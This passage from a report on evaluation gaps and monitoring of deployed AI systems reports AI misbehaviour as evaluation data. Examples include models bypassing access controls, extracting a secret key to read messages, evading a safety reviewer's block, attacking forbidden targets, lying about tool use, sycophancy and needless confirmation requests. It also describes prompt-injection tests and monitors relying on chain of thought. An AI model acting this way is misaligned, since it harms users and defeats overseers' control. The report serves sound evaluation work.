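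For now, a system card is the natural place for such entries. Amironesei and Dunietz define a model as its architecture and parameters (its weights). That excludes the filters and instructions around it, which account for many differences between a test and a product. They explain that NIST found no principled basis for including some of these components and leaving out others. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, has pressed NIST for stronger guidance on systems, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. The group has a point, since a developer that documents only the model has nowhere to record that it ran a test with the filters off.

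### A difference that only the deployer can know

Each depot knows about its own lamps, and the parcel company knows about its own photographs. The company can't visit every customer, and some customers may not want visitors. Hospitals have stronger reasons to refuse visits, because the relevant facts are in patients' records.

The developer can then supply half an entry and leave the rest to the deployer:

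> In the test, 10% of labels were under 100 lux. Accuracy was 98% above that level and 80% below it. You can estimate accuracy on your own labels by measuring the share below 100 lux, multiplying that share by 80 and the remaining share by 98, and adding the results.

The company never needs to learn anything about the depot, but it does have to release the two separate accuracies.

This division of work suits differences that a deployer can measure with ordinary equipment. It is less suitable for sepsis, where a hospital would need to know how severe its cases are and whether they begin inside or outside the hospital, and the developer may not know which of these matters most. The developer and deployer then have to work on the entry together, with an owner at the developer responsible for describing the test and an owner at the deployer responsible for describing the use. One of these owners,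 preferably named in the contract, also has to compare the two descriptions. Otherwise each may assume that the other has done it.

Whoever holds the data also has an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues describe this problem for companies that operate automated cars. These companies have the best evidence about the cars' safety and the most to gain from a favourable reading of it. Similarly, a depot manager who wants a refund may blame the camera for errors caused by lamps that nobody replaced. Lin and colleagues favour open definitions and methods, outside audits and controlled access to the data, so that others can repeat the work. They do not recommend excluding the interested party, because nobody else may be able to do the analysis.

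If the deployer won't measure the difference or won't share the results, the developer can still write "not examined: only the deployer can check this". This entry is more useful than a blank because a regulator or later buyer will know whom to ask.

### Publishing an entry or keeping it internal

Most people who could use an entry have no access to a developer's internal files. A depot comparing three suppliers needs the information before it signs a contract. A patient whose hospital uses a sepsis model is affected by the system but never signs a contract with the developer. Amironesei and Dunietz observe that public documents help outsiders judge whether a model suits their purpose, and make the developer's decisions easier to examine. They also note that staff often behave differently when they expect others to see their decisions. An engineer who knows that customers will read the "condition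 expected" field has a reason to measure the light.

There are sound reasons to withhold some details. An entry may identify a customer or reveal how many parcels it handles. At a small hospital, results for a rare condition could point to individual patients. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), commenting on NIST's earlier outline for documentation, welcomed the outline's exceptions for security, privacy and proprietary information. Long public documents are also harder to keep current, as Amironesei and Dunietz point out, and readers can miss an important entry among many trivial ones.

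Publishing entries could also make them less frank. An engineer who expects a competitor's salespeople or a plaintiff's lawyer to read the record may go back to vague phrases such as "performance may vary". This is the best argument for writing the full entry internally first and then editing a copy for release.

These objections rarely apply to every field in the record. The parcel company can leave out the depot's name, its volume and the dates of the visit, and still publish one sentence: "Where most labels are under 100 lux, expect accuracy of about 80%, compared with 96.2% in our test." That gives nothing useful to an attacker and little to a competitor. The company may lose some sales to night depots, but that is a poor reason for secrecy when the 96.2% is already in its brochure. A developer that publishes a score to attract customers should also publish any known difference that would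 substantially change that score for them.

A difference is harder to document publicly when the details would help attackers. Suppose a developer finds that its chatbot's filter misses many dangerous requests in one language. Naming the language in public would tell attackers which one to use. The developer could publish that the filter is less reliable in some languages than its English test results suggest, and give the full entry to regulators and to customers who serve speakers of that language. Once the developer has repaired the filter, it no longer has this reason to withhold the name.

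## Estimating the gap before release

The parcel company could forecast the system's accuracy at the night depot because it had measured the light there and already had test results for dim labels. More often, a developer doesn't yet know which differences exist, let alone how they will affect the results. It can find out by methods ranging from talking to the sorters to letting one shift use the system. The methods closest to real use reveal the most, but they cost more and come later, when the system is harder to change.

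| Method | What the parcel company does | A difference it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured anticipation | Interviews sorters and lists ways the work could go wrong | Some senders write addresses by hand | How many labels the system will misread |
| Stress test | Darkens and blurs the test photographs step by step | Accuracy collapses in very weak light | How often a depot is that dark |
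| Validation at another site | Tests on photographs from a second depot | A different camera lowers accuracy | Whatever is peculiar to a third depot |
| Silent running | Runs the system for a month while sorters work as before | The moving belt blurs labels | Whether sorters will stop checking the readings |
| Staged release | Lets one shift act on the readings | Sorters accept wrong postcodes | Rare errors, and anything nobody measures |

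### Interviews, hazard analysis and test scenarios

Structured anticipation means working out, before anyone tests a system, where it could fail. The simplest form is an interview in the place of use. A sorter at the belt will point out things that wouldn't come up on the phone, such as the shiny tape that some senders stick over the address.

Hazard analysis is more systematic. Engineers go through a system part by part and write down how each part could fail, what would happen as a result and how anyone would notice. For example, if a lamp over the belt burns out, the system may misread postcodes, and nobody will know until customers complain. The team then ranks the failures by how severe, how likely and how hard to notice they are. These rankings help a developer decide what to test first, but they can't measure the size of a gap because they are judgements.

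Choong, Greene and colleagues interviewed 17 experts from the US financial sector to turn such knowledge into tests (*Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, 2026). Each expert received a worksheet with questions about a use of AI, the sector, the people involved, the intended outcomes, the likely benefits and harms, and the measures of success. The worksheet distinguishes direct users, such as a loan officer, from indirect users, such as the applicant whose loan depends on the output. The interviews produced six uses, including drafting credit memos and supporting call-centre staff. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then expanded these into 107 detailed scenarios in three steps, with researchers checking its output after each one.

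All six uses were internal. The experts stressed that their industry "can't get it wrong" with customers, and Choong and colleagues suggest that the experts either avoided customer-facing uses or were reluctant to discuss them. The 107 scenarios add detail to the six uses but no new uses, so they leave out those in which a mistake would reach the public most directly. The researchers have not yet formally tested their checklist for deciding when a scenario is ready.

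A more basic objection is that people use AI in ways that neither they nor the developer would predict in an interview. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, call this variability "user entropy". They argue that scripted tests remove it and that small pilots record it in formats that nobody can compare across workplaces. They propose that large panels of people carry out realistic tasks with commercial systems and describe how they used, repurposed or abandoned them. The infrastructure is still in development, so there are no results yet. Panel members with assigned tasks also have less at stake than employees with deadlines, just as the paid volunteers who consulted chatbots about imaginary illnesses had less at stake than real patients.

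### Stress tests

A stress test exposes a system to harder conditions than its users are likely to meet, to find out where it starts to fail. The parcel company could darken its photographs in steps and might find that accuracy is 88% at 80 lux, 78% at 50 and 35% at 20. These figures would be more useful than a single one for everything under 100 lux, because the manager of a depot at around 50 lux could expect about 78% accuracy and would know that it would fall sharply if a few more lamps went out. But a photograph darkened by software may lack the grain and blur of one taken in weak light, so the company would need to check a few of these figures with real photographs.

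For language models, the hard conditions are often attacks. The security company Gray Swan tested GPT-6 Astra on 1,810 attacks that hide malicious instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as a web page. OpenAI reports in the model's system card that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence that Astra is harder to attack. To estimate incidents per year, a customer would also need to know how often attackers will try and how persistent they will be.

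Stress tests can also make a model look better behaved than it is. In one, OpenAI gave models extremely difficult hacking exercises and planted an easier but forbidden target nearby. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of attempts and Astra in none. In another, after a safety reviewer blocked one of the model's actions, Sol tried to get round the block in 5% of runs and Astra never did. But when OpenAI simulated ordinary office coding work, Astra sometimes bypassed access controls without asking. OpenAI warns in the card that zero failures in such stress tests don't establish that the model will respect every boundary elsewhere.

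### One external validation or many local ones

Medical researchers have argued for years about how to check a prediction model before a hospital relies on it. *External validation* means testing the model on patients whose data weren't used to develop it, usually from another hospital or a later period. *Local validation* means testing it on patients at the hospital that plans to use it.

The best argument for external validation is that a model can do well in its original setting by relying on patterns that may not hold elsewhere. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that detected hip fractures in X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78 on test images from the same hospitals as its training images. When its evaluators compared patients of similar age, weight and symptoms, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched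 the scanner and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52, hardly better than guessing. The model had apparently relied on how hospitals handled patients who probably had a fracture. It would have passed a local test with the same scanners and routines, and the hospital would have discovered the problem when it bought a new scanner.

*From bedside to bench* (2026) calls external validation essential for any tool that hospitals will use outside the setting where it was developed. *Machine learning and artificial intelligence research for patient benefit* (2020) says that independent investigators should ideally carry it out. A hospital that has just paid for a model has reasons to want it to work, so its own staff may test it less sceptically than outsiders would.

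The argument for local validation is that results vary too much between hospitals for one outside test to be enough. Van Calster and colleagues cite a model that predicts deaths among hospital patients with Covid-19, which researchers tested on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. Overall, 65 patients died for every 100 deaths predicted, but the 95% prediction interval for a new group of patients ran from 23 to 189 deaths per 100 predicted. A hospital that knew only the overall figure couldn't tell whether the model would predict about four times as many deaths as occurred there or only about half as many.

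Evaluation results can also become outdated. EuroSCORE, a model that estimates the risk of death after heart surgery, gave an average risk of 5.6% in Britain and Ireland around 2001, when 4.1% of patients died. By 2011 it gave an average of 7.6%, but 2.8% died. Its AUROC had not systematically worsened, so a hospital that checked only whether the model ranked patients correctly would have missed the growing overestimate. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that no model is ever truly validated. They recommend a local study before use and suggest further checks afterwards. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (2024) also objects to the word "validated", because readers may mistake it for approval. According to *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025), calls for testing at each site are growing.

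The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. *From bedside to bench* also says that no tool is ever fully validated and that external validation must be repeated. In practice, they disagree about what a hospital may rely on when time and money are short. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (2026) sensibly recommends matching the validation to the intended use. Local tests matter most for a model that a hospital builds for itself, but a company selling a model to hundreds of hospitals first needs evidence that the model works beyond the site where it was developed. Each buyer still needs a local check, if only to choose an alert threshold. For Epic's second sepsis model, the threshold varied widely between health systems.

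Supporters of local validation tend to overlook how much data it needs. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a validation needs at least 100 to 200 cases of the less common outcome. If 2% of patients develop the condition, that means records for 5,000 to 10,000 patients, which a small hospital may take years to collect. The hospital could pool its records with those of similar hospitals. If the developer has published results for each site and not just the average, the hospital could also look at those from the most similar site.

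### Silent running

Validation studies usually rely on stored records that researchers have cleaned and put into a standard format. In a *silent trial*, the model receives new cases as they arrive, but clinicians don't see its output. This can reveal faults in the live data feed without putting patients at risk from the model's mistakes.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a test at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto of a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. The researchers had developed the model on images of 1,643 kidneys, and its AUROC was 0.90 on a randomly chosen fifth of these. Between August and December 2020 they ran it silently on 523 more kidneys. Its AUROC was 0.50, the same as guessing, and at the chosen threshold it flagged every kidney.

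The main cause of the low AUROC was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and running the new images through the same preparation steps had not removed the difference. When the team also saved the prepared images as JPEGs, the AUROC rose to 0.85. Differences between the patients had also been plausible causes. The new patients were younger, at 35 weeks on average against 61, and a different share of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, but giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney had raised the AUROC only to 0.51. After retraining, the model reached 0.91 on a second silent set of 711 kidneys.

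A record of the evaluation conditions that included the file format might have saved the team much of this search. But few people would think to write down that detail, which is a reason to run silent trials even where the documentation is good. The second trial also showed how much work the model might save. The model caught 97% of the infants' kidneys that needed surgery but cleared only 54% of those that didn't.

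A silent trial can't show how doctors will respond to the model or how acting on its predictions would change outcomes, because doctors never see its output. The AUROC would be the same even if doctors would ignore the model's warnings or stop looking closely at images it had cleared. Kwong and colleagues were still able to time the software, which took an untrained user less than a minute, and ask families how they felt about it.

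### Deployment simulation

A developer can do something similar with a chatbot by replaying old conversations. In *deployment simulation*, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI test a new model on real conversations from an earlier release to forecast how it will behave in use. The method has five steps:

1. **Sample.** The researchers pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
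2. **Generate.** The new model writes the next answer, in software as close as possible to the real product.
3. **Audit.** An automated search looks through the answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. **Forecast.** The researchers fix the marking instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, and another language model applies them. If 20 of 100,000 answers show a fault, the forecast is 20 per 100,000.
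5. **Check.** After release, the researchers mark real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the rates.

Because the conversations are a random sample, the forecast needs no reweighting as long as people use the new model as they used the old one. The conversations also give the model few signs that it is being tested, as indicated by the similar rates at which GPT-5.2 flagged real and simulated chats as tests. The method covers only the next answer, so it can't show how a conversation would have continued if the new model had taken it in another direction. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

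### How good the forecasts were

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about the use of tools, and they made similar forecasts for earlier releases after the fact. They report a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7.

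The simulation succeeded most clearly at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. The researchers compared it with OpenAI's usual tests, which use hard prompts that earlier models had failed on. Across three releases, both methods applied in 13 cases where the true rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of these cases, and the hard prompts did so in seven.

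That comparison somewhat overstates the simulation's advantage. Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where the models had made no errors on the prompts either before or after, so the prompts predicted no direction. In the ten cases where the hard prompts did predict one, they were right seven times and the simulation nine times. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, and the researchers worked out the rest in hindsight. With small changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16. The simulation still did better in each comparison, and a test on which every model makes zero errors is of little use for forecasting.

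Forecasts of the rates themselves were less accurate. The table gives rates, in cases per 100,000 answers, for seven of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, chosen to include the best and worst forecasts.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
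| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating facts it has reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do a calculation while behaving as if it had searched for information. The forecast was for this behaviour to become less common between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but it became three times as common, which made the forecast too low by a factor of 21. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have given a much closer estimate.

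Overall, the simulation did not clearly outperform the assumption of "no change". It was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse, and the researchers' statistical test gave no support for an advantage (p = 0.66). A forecast is penalized more the less probable it made the observed number of cases, so common behaviours and large misses affect the average most. The simulation's gain on lying about tools nearly cancelled out its loss on false statements, and its largest remaining loss was on calculator hacking.

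Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation beat an assumption of "no change" in eight of the 11 cases where a behaviour's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. Large changes matter most to a developer, but a developer can't tell before release which behaviours will change that much, and assuming no change is bound to do badly for those that do. The result suggests that the simulation detects large changes but also gives false signals for other behaviours. If it forecasts a sharp rise, the developer has good reason to investigate, but the forecast rate isn't yet reliable enough to publish without a wide margin of error.

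The researchers registered their first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. They then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The published results use the second set, so those forecasts were blind but not made before release. The first set did no better against the "no change" baseline, beating it in 11 of 20 cases (p = 0.64). After seeing the outcomes, the team also found that it had entered GPT-5.2's rate of false statements as 74 instead of 267.7. It reported that correcting the figure turned the simulation's small average advantage into a small disadvantage.

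### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because people use the new model differently or because the simulation differs from the real product. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, Williams and colleagues could separate the two by running it through the simulation again, this time on conversations from its own release:

forecast ÷ true rate = (simulated rate on old conversations ÷ simulated rate on new conversations) × (simulated rate on new conversations ÷ true rate)

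The first factor compares old and new conversations in the same simulation, so it measures the effect of changed usage. The second compares the simulation with the real product on conversations from the same release, so it measures how closely the simulation matches the product. Suppose the simulated rate is 10 on old conversations and 20 on new ones, and the rate in real use is 40. The forecast is then a quarter of the true rate, with changed usage and the simulation each contributing a factor of a half. The two errors can also cancel out, so a forecast can be accurate even when both are present.

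For GPT-5.4, the simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the product, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that the main cause was software that generated answers differently from the live product, and they say they have since dealt with it. That is encouraging, because engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict users' behaviour. But the four models were closely related and had similar uses. Williams and colleagues caution that their results don't show the method would work for a model that can do something quite new, which people would then start asking for.

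There is less evidence that the audit can find unknown problems, because the researchers knew of only one new kind of misbehaviour in these releases. This was calculator hacking, a fairly common fault that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The researchers found afterwards that an audit of simulated conversations would have caught it before release.

### Public conversations and simulated tools

Outside researchers cannot access ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose contributors agreed to its release. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with three newer models. Their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Using the replays, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% by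 chance.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found these forecasts surprisingly accurate, given how old the conversations are. The errors still varied widely, with 95% of forecasts falling within a factor of about 11 of the true rate. For six behaviours linked to tool use, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, so they are weak evidence of how an agent behaves when it works for an hour. An outside auditor could use WildChat to look for common faults in a chatbot, but not to vouch for a coding agent.

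Tool use is difficult to recreate even with private data. A coding agent may read files, run commands and contact other computers hundreds of times in one task, and the state of those files and computers has usually changed since. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the damage that the test is meant to forecast. OpenAI therefore has a second language model simulate the tools' responses.

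To test how realistic the simulated runs were, the researchers showed another model pairs of real and simulated runs and asked it to judge which was real. With a basic simulator, the model picked the simulated run only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% when the researchers gave the simulator the original run, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. A rate of 50% would mean that the model couldn't tell the runs apart. However, the researchers had tuned the simulator against this type of judge, and a better one might still notice differences.

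OpenAI used the method on GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. It replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, once with Astra and once with GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, in 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). In one of Astra's flagged runs, the user had asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used the key to read messages. The judge mistook Astra's simulated runs for real ones 42.6% of the time.

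Both models had the same tasks and tools, so faults in the simulation probably affected them similarly, and the difference is too large to be due to chance. Astra's reasoning mentioned a test more often than Sol's, but the difference in serious flags remained when OpenAI excluded those runs. However, the monitor judged the models by their chain of thought, and according to the same card, Astra's is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. Some of the fall may therefore come from the monitor detecting less rather than the model behaving better. OpenAI also cautions that its staff's tasks differ from customers', so the result isn't a direct measure of safety outside the company.

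### Failures too rare to appear in a sample

If a failure occurs in a share p of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in a random sample of n conversations is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−np)

If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of one million will contain 0.1 failures on average (np = 0.1), so the chance of seeing at least one is about 10%.

| How often the failure occurs | Chance of at least one in a sample of a million |
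|---|---|
| Once in 100,000 conversations | More than 99.9% |
| Once in a million | 63% |
| Once in 10 million | 10% |
| Once in 100 million | 1% |

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would happen about ten times a day in a chatbot that handles 100 million conversations daily, but about nine in ten simulations of a million conversations would contain no example of it. A developer would need to simulate about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If a million simulated conversations contain no failure of some kind, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about three in a million, but not that the failure never happens.

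One example may not be enough either, because the marker could miss it and a single odd answer is easy to dismiss. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred at least ten times in the sample. With about 700,000 conversations, and allowing for up to ten new kinds, they could rule out only problems that occur more than about once in 35,000 conversations. OpenAI puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages for behaviours it already tracks.

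A developer can do better by sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards. Suppose the once-in-10-million failure occurs only in conversations about medicine doses, which make up one conversation in 1,000. Within that group the failure occurs once in 10,000 conversations, so a sample of a million of them would contain about 100 failures. The developer would then divide the measured rate by 1,000 to get the overall rate. This works only if someone has guessed where the failure occurs, so even a company with millions of conversations to replay still needs interviews, hazard analysis and stress tests.

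### Staged release and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

In a staged release, a developer gives the system to a few users first, then to more if the results are good. This comes closest to real use because real people act on the output and change their habits in response. It can reveal effects that silent running and replayed conversations cannot. But it exposes people to the faults it is meant to find. A short trial will also miss slow effects, and the developer learns only about the effects they measure.

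In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model too eager to please. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update's results on standard tests before release generally looked good. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, in which a small group of users got the update while others kept the old version, and those with the update seemed to like it.

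Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI relied on the favourable measurements instead and launched the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

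No test required for release measured excessive agreement. The A/B test counted, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also added as a training signal. Users may well prefer answers that flatter them, so training pushed the model towards such answers, which then raised its score in the A/B test. Adding more users would have made the test's results more precise, but they still would not have measured excessive agreement.

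The testers' warning was less clear than it sounds in hindsight. None of them explicitly flagged excessive agreement in the hands-on testing, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so the episode can't show that impressions are generally more reliable than measurements. The newer method might not have helped either. Of the 20 behaviours it tracked, encouraging emotional reliance is one of the closest to excessive agreement, and GPT-5.4 did this three times as often as the simulation had forecast.

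OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and promising to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when test results are good. It also planned an optional early trial for users willing to give direct feedback. A vague warning can also be investigated before the launch decision. The company could have recorded the testers' unease as a suspected difference between what its tests measured and what users needed, and given someone a few days to look into it. That person could have replayed a few hundred ordinary conversations with both versions and counted how often each agreed with a user who was wrong.

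## Keeping the record current after release

In its entry for the night depot, dated 4 November 2026, the parcel company forecast an accuracy of 80.9%. By the following summer, that forecast may be wrong for any of four reasons.

| Why the entry is false | Example at the depot | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| The surroundings drift | Dust gathers on the new lamps | A new measurement |
| Someone modifies the system | The company replaces version 3.2 with version 3.3 | A new version of the record |
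| Use spreads to a new purpose | Staff start using the camera at the returns desk, where most labels are handwritten | A new scope |
| The entry was wrong from the start | The engineer's light meter was faulty | A correction |

*Drift* is a change over time in the data that a deployed system receives, or in the relation between those data and the correct answers. It can happen even when the system itself has not changed, so a developer that reviews its records only at each new release will miss it.

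A new measurement affects decisions from now on, but the November figure is still accurate for November. Because a correction also affects past decisions, managers who used the faulty figure to set rosters and anyone who copied it into another document need to know about it. If the company records the error as drift, these people won't learn that they relied on a mistake. Overwriting an accurate old score whenever conditions change makes it impossible to work out later what changed.

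A fall in accuracy doesn't reveal its own cause. Suppose accuracy at another depot drops from 81% in November to 74% in April, and the company installed version 3.3 there in March. It can run both versions on photographs from both months:

| | November photographs | April photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Version 3.2 | 81% | 75% |
| Version 3.3 | 80% | 74% |

Six of the seven points come from the surroundings and one from the update. The company can find this out only if it kept the old version and the old photographs. A customer that uses a language model over the internet often can't run this comparison, because the developer eventually withdraws old versions. The customer can still save a fixed set of its own questions with the old model's answers, then ask the new model the same questions.

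### Measuring drift in the inputs

Lenders have long used the *population stability index* to check whether current loan applicants still resemble the people on whom they built a credit score. It works for any input that an engineer can sort into groups. If e is a group's share of the inputs at the start and a is its share now, then

index = sum over all groups of (a − e) × ln(a ÷ e)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The index is zero if no share has changed.

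Take the company's handheld reader at the depot where 30% of labels were dim. Over the winter, the share rises to 50%.

| Light | Share at the start (e) | Share now (a) | a − e | ln(a ÷ e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.511 | 0.102 |
| Good | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.20 | −0.336 | 0.067 |

The index is the sum of the products, about 0.17. Analysts conventionally call a value below 0.1 negligible, one from 0.1 to 0.25 moderate, and anything higher large, so this shift is moderate.

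The reader gets 95% of well-lit labels right and 70% of dim ones, so its expected accuracy falls from 87.5% to 82.5%. This five-point drop is the 20-point rise in the share of dim labels multiplied by the 25-point difference in accuracy. The index does not take accuracy into account, so it would also be 0.17 for a reader that was equally accurate in any light, even though that reader's expected accuracy would not change.

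The result also depends on how the engineer groups the labels. If every label under 100 lux counts as dim, the index stays at zero even if the typical dim label drops from 80 lux to 20, a level at which the camera system would misread most labels. Finer groups would show that change but need more data. With ten equal groups and 100 labels in each sample, the index averages about 0.18 by chance when nothing has changed.

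### Checking the answers as well

Some changes set off an alarm and do no harm, and others do harm without setting off an alarm.

| Change at the depot | Index for light | Accuracy of the handheld reader |
|---|---|---|
| Dim labels rise from 30% to 50% | 0.17 | Falls from 87.5% to 82.5% |
| Dim labels fall from 50% to 30% | 0.17 | Rises from 82.5% to 87.5% |
| Senders switch from brown parcels to grey | 0 (large for colour) | Stays the same |
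| The postal service moves a tenth of addresses to new districts | 0 | Falls from 87.5% to about 79% |

Monitoring the inputs could not catch the change of districts, because the labels look the same as before. To detect it, someone has to compare a sample of readings with the correct answers.

The size of that sample determines how small a change the check can detect. If the depot checks 400 random labels and raises an alarm when the result falls outside the range expected from chance, it will notice a fall from 87.5% to 82.5% about four times in five. With 100 labels, it will notice about one time in three. Limits that are too tight cause false alarms. A monthly check with a 5% risk of a false alarm has a 46% chance of at least one in a year. The November entry is therefore reopened only if the result is below 76% or above 86%, roughly five points either side of the forecast, since chance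 in the check and in the original test together account for just over 4.5 points.

Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) argue in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that all oversight of deployed systems should be treated in this way, as an estimate of the risk that a system is breaking a stated limit. They offer a research programme rather than a finished tool, but their example of COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, shows why the limit has to be stated first. The news organisation ProPublica found that the software wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Its developer replied that a given score meant the same risk for every group. The two sides reached opposite conclusions from the same data because they had chosen different definitions of fairness.

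An input alarm can still help the company decide when an extra label check is worthwhile. Checking labels takes a sorter's time, while a light meter can run every night with almost no work.

### When right answers come late or never

A parcel with a misread postcode may take a week to come back from the wrong city, and a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, so an error count taken too early will be too low. If 120 of last week's misread parcels have come back so far, and 60% of past returns arrived within this time, the likely total is 120 ÷ 0.6 = 200. This estimate assumes that delays haven't changed, so a strike at another depot would make it wrong. The delivery company should also record each error under the date the postcode was read, or it may blame a new version for the old one's mistakes.

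Sometimes the correct answers become available for only some of the cases. Sorters at the night depot check every label that the system marks as doubtful. Suppose it marks 15% of labels and gets 40% of those right, and gets 88% of the rest right. Overall accuracy is 81%, but the sorters see only the marked labels, so they won't notice if accuracy on the others falls. The random sample therefore has to include labels that the system did not mark.

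For much of what a chatbot writes, developers never get a right answer to check it against. They can instead have people or another model mark a random sample of conversations, as OpenAI's researchers did when they checked their forecasts. A developer that switches to a better marker needs to mark some old conversations with both the old and new markers, because otherwise a stricter marker would make the chatbot seem to have got worse.

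Overrides, complaints and thumbs-down ratings come in quickly and are easy to collect. They can help decide when to run a check, but good ratings don't rule out a problem. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI rolled back for sycophancy had good ratings.

### Changes within a single release

A model's behaviour can change during a single release, so one record per release may not be enough. Williams and colleagues followed the rates of misbehaviours that OpenAI tracks through several ChatGPT releases. For a typical behaviour, the rate varied more within a release than between releases. However, the largest changes, those above the 75th percentile, were bigger between releases than within them.

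OpenAI updated the model's standing instructions and made other adjustments while each release was in use, so some of the variation in this comparison may come from OpenAI and some from users. Either way, a rate for GPT-5.2 is incomplete without the weeks it covers and the instructions in force at the time. A customer that reviews its records only when a new model arrives will miss most of the ordinary variation, and one that reviews them only in January and July may not notice a large jump for months.

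A model can change while its name stays the same. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI notes that its comparison scores for earlier models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. Two cards can therefore give different scores for GPT-5.6 Sol even if both are correct.

### What stands in the way of monitoring

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4) examines why monitoring is hard in practice. It draws on a review of 87 papers and on three workshops that NIST held in April and May 2025. The workshops brought together 33 people from federal agencies, 26 invited outside experts and 157 participants in a larger meeting. The report sorts the findings into six categories of monitoring. The last column shows how each one applies to the parcel system.

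| Category | The question | What might reopen an entry |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | A check finds more misread labels |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Readings arrive after the parcel has passed |
| Human factors | Is the system clear to people, and is its output good? | Sorters stop checking doubtful labels |
| Security | Can it withstand attack and misuse? | Someone prints labels that divert parcels |
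| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | A new privacy law limits how long photographs may be kept |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it help people to flourish? | Villages with unusual addresses always get their post late |

Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, while security took up a smaller share. This suggests researchers have paid too little attention to how people work with these systems, though the difference also depends on who attended the workshop.

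The worst obstacle to keeping a record is that different parties hold the facts. A developer doesn't know how customers use its model unless a deployer watches and reports back. A deployer may not know which data, components or safeguards are in the product it bought. Workshop participants described struggling to keep up as vendors added features to tools the participants had already approved. Even inside one company, staff may use AI through personal accounts that no one monitors. With open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, there may be no central party to monitor use, and the developer can't recall a faulty version.

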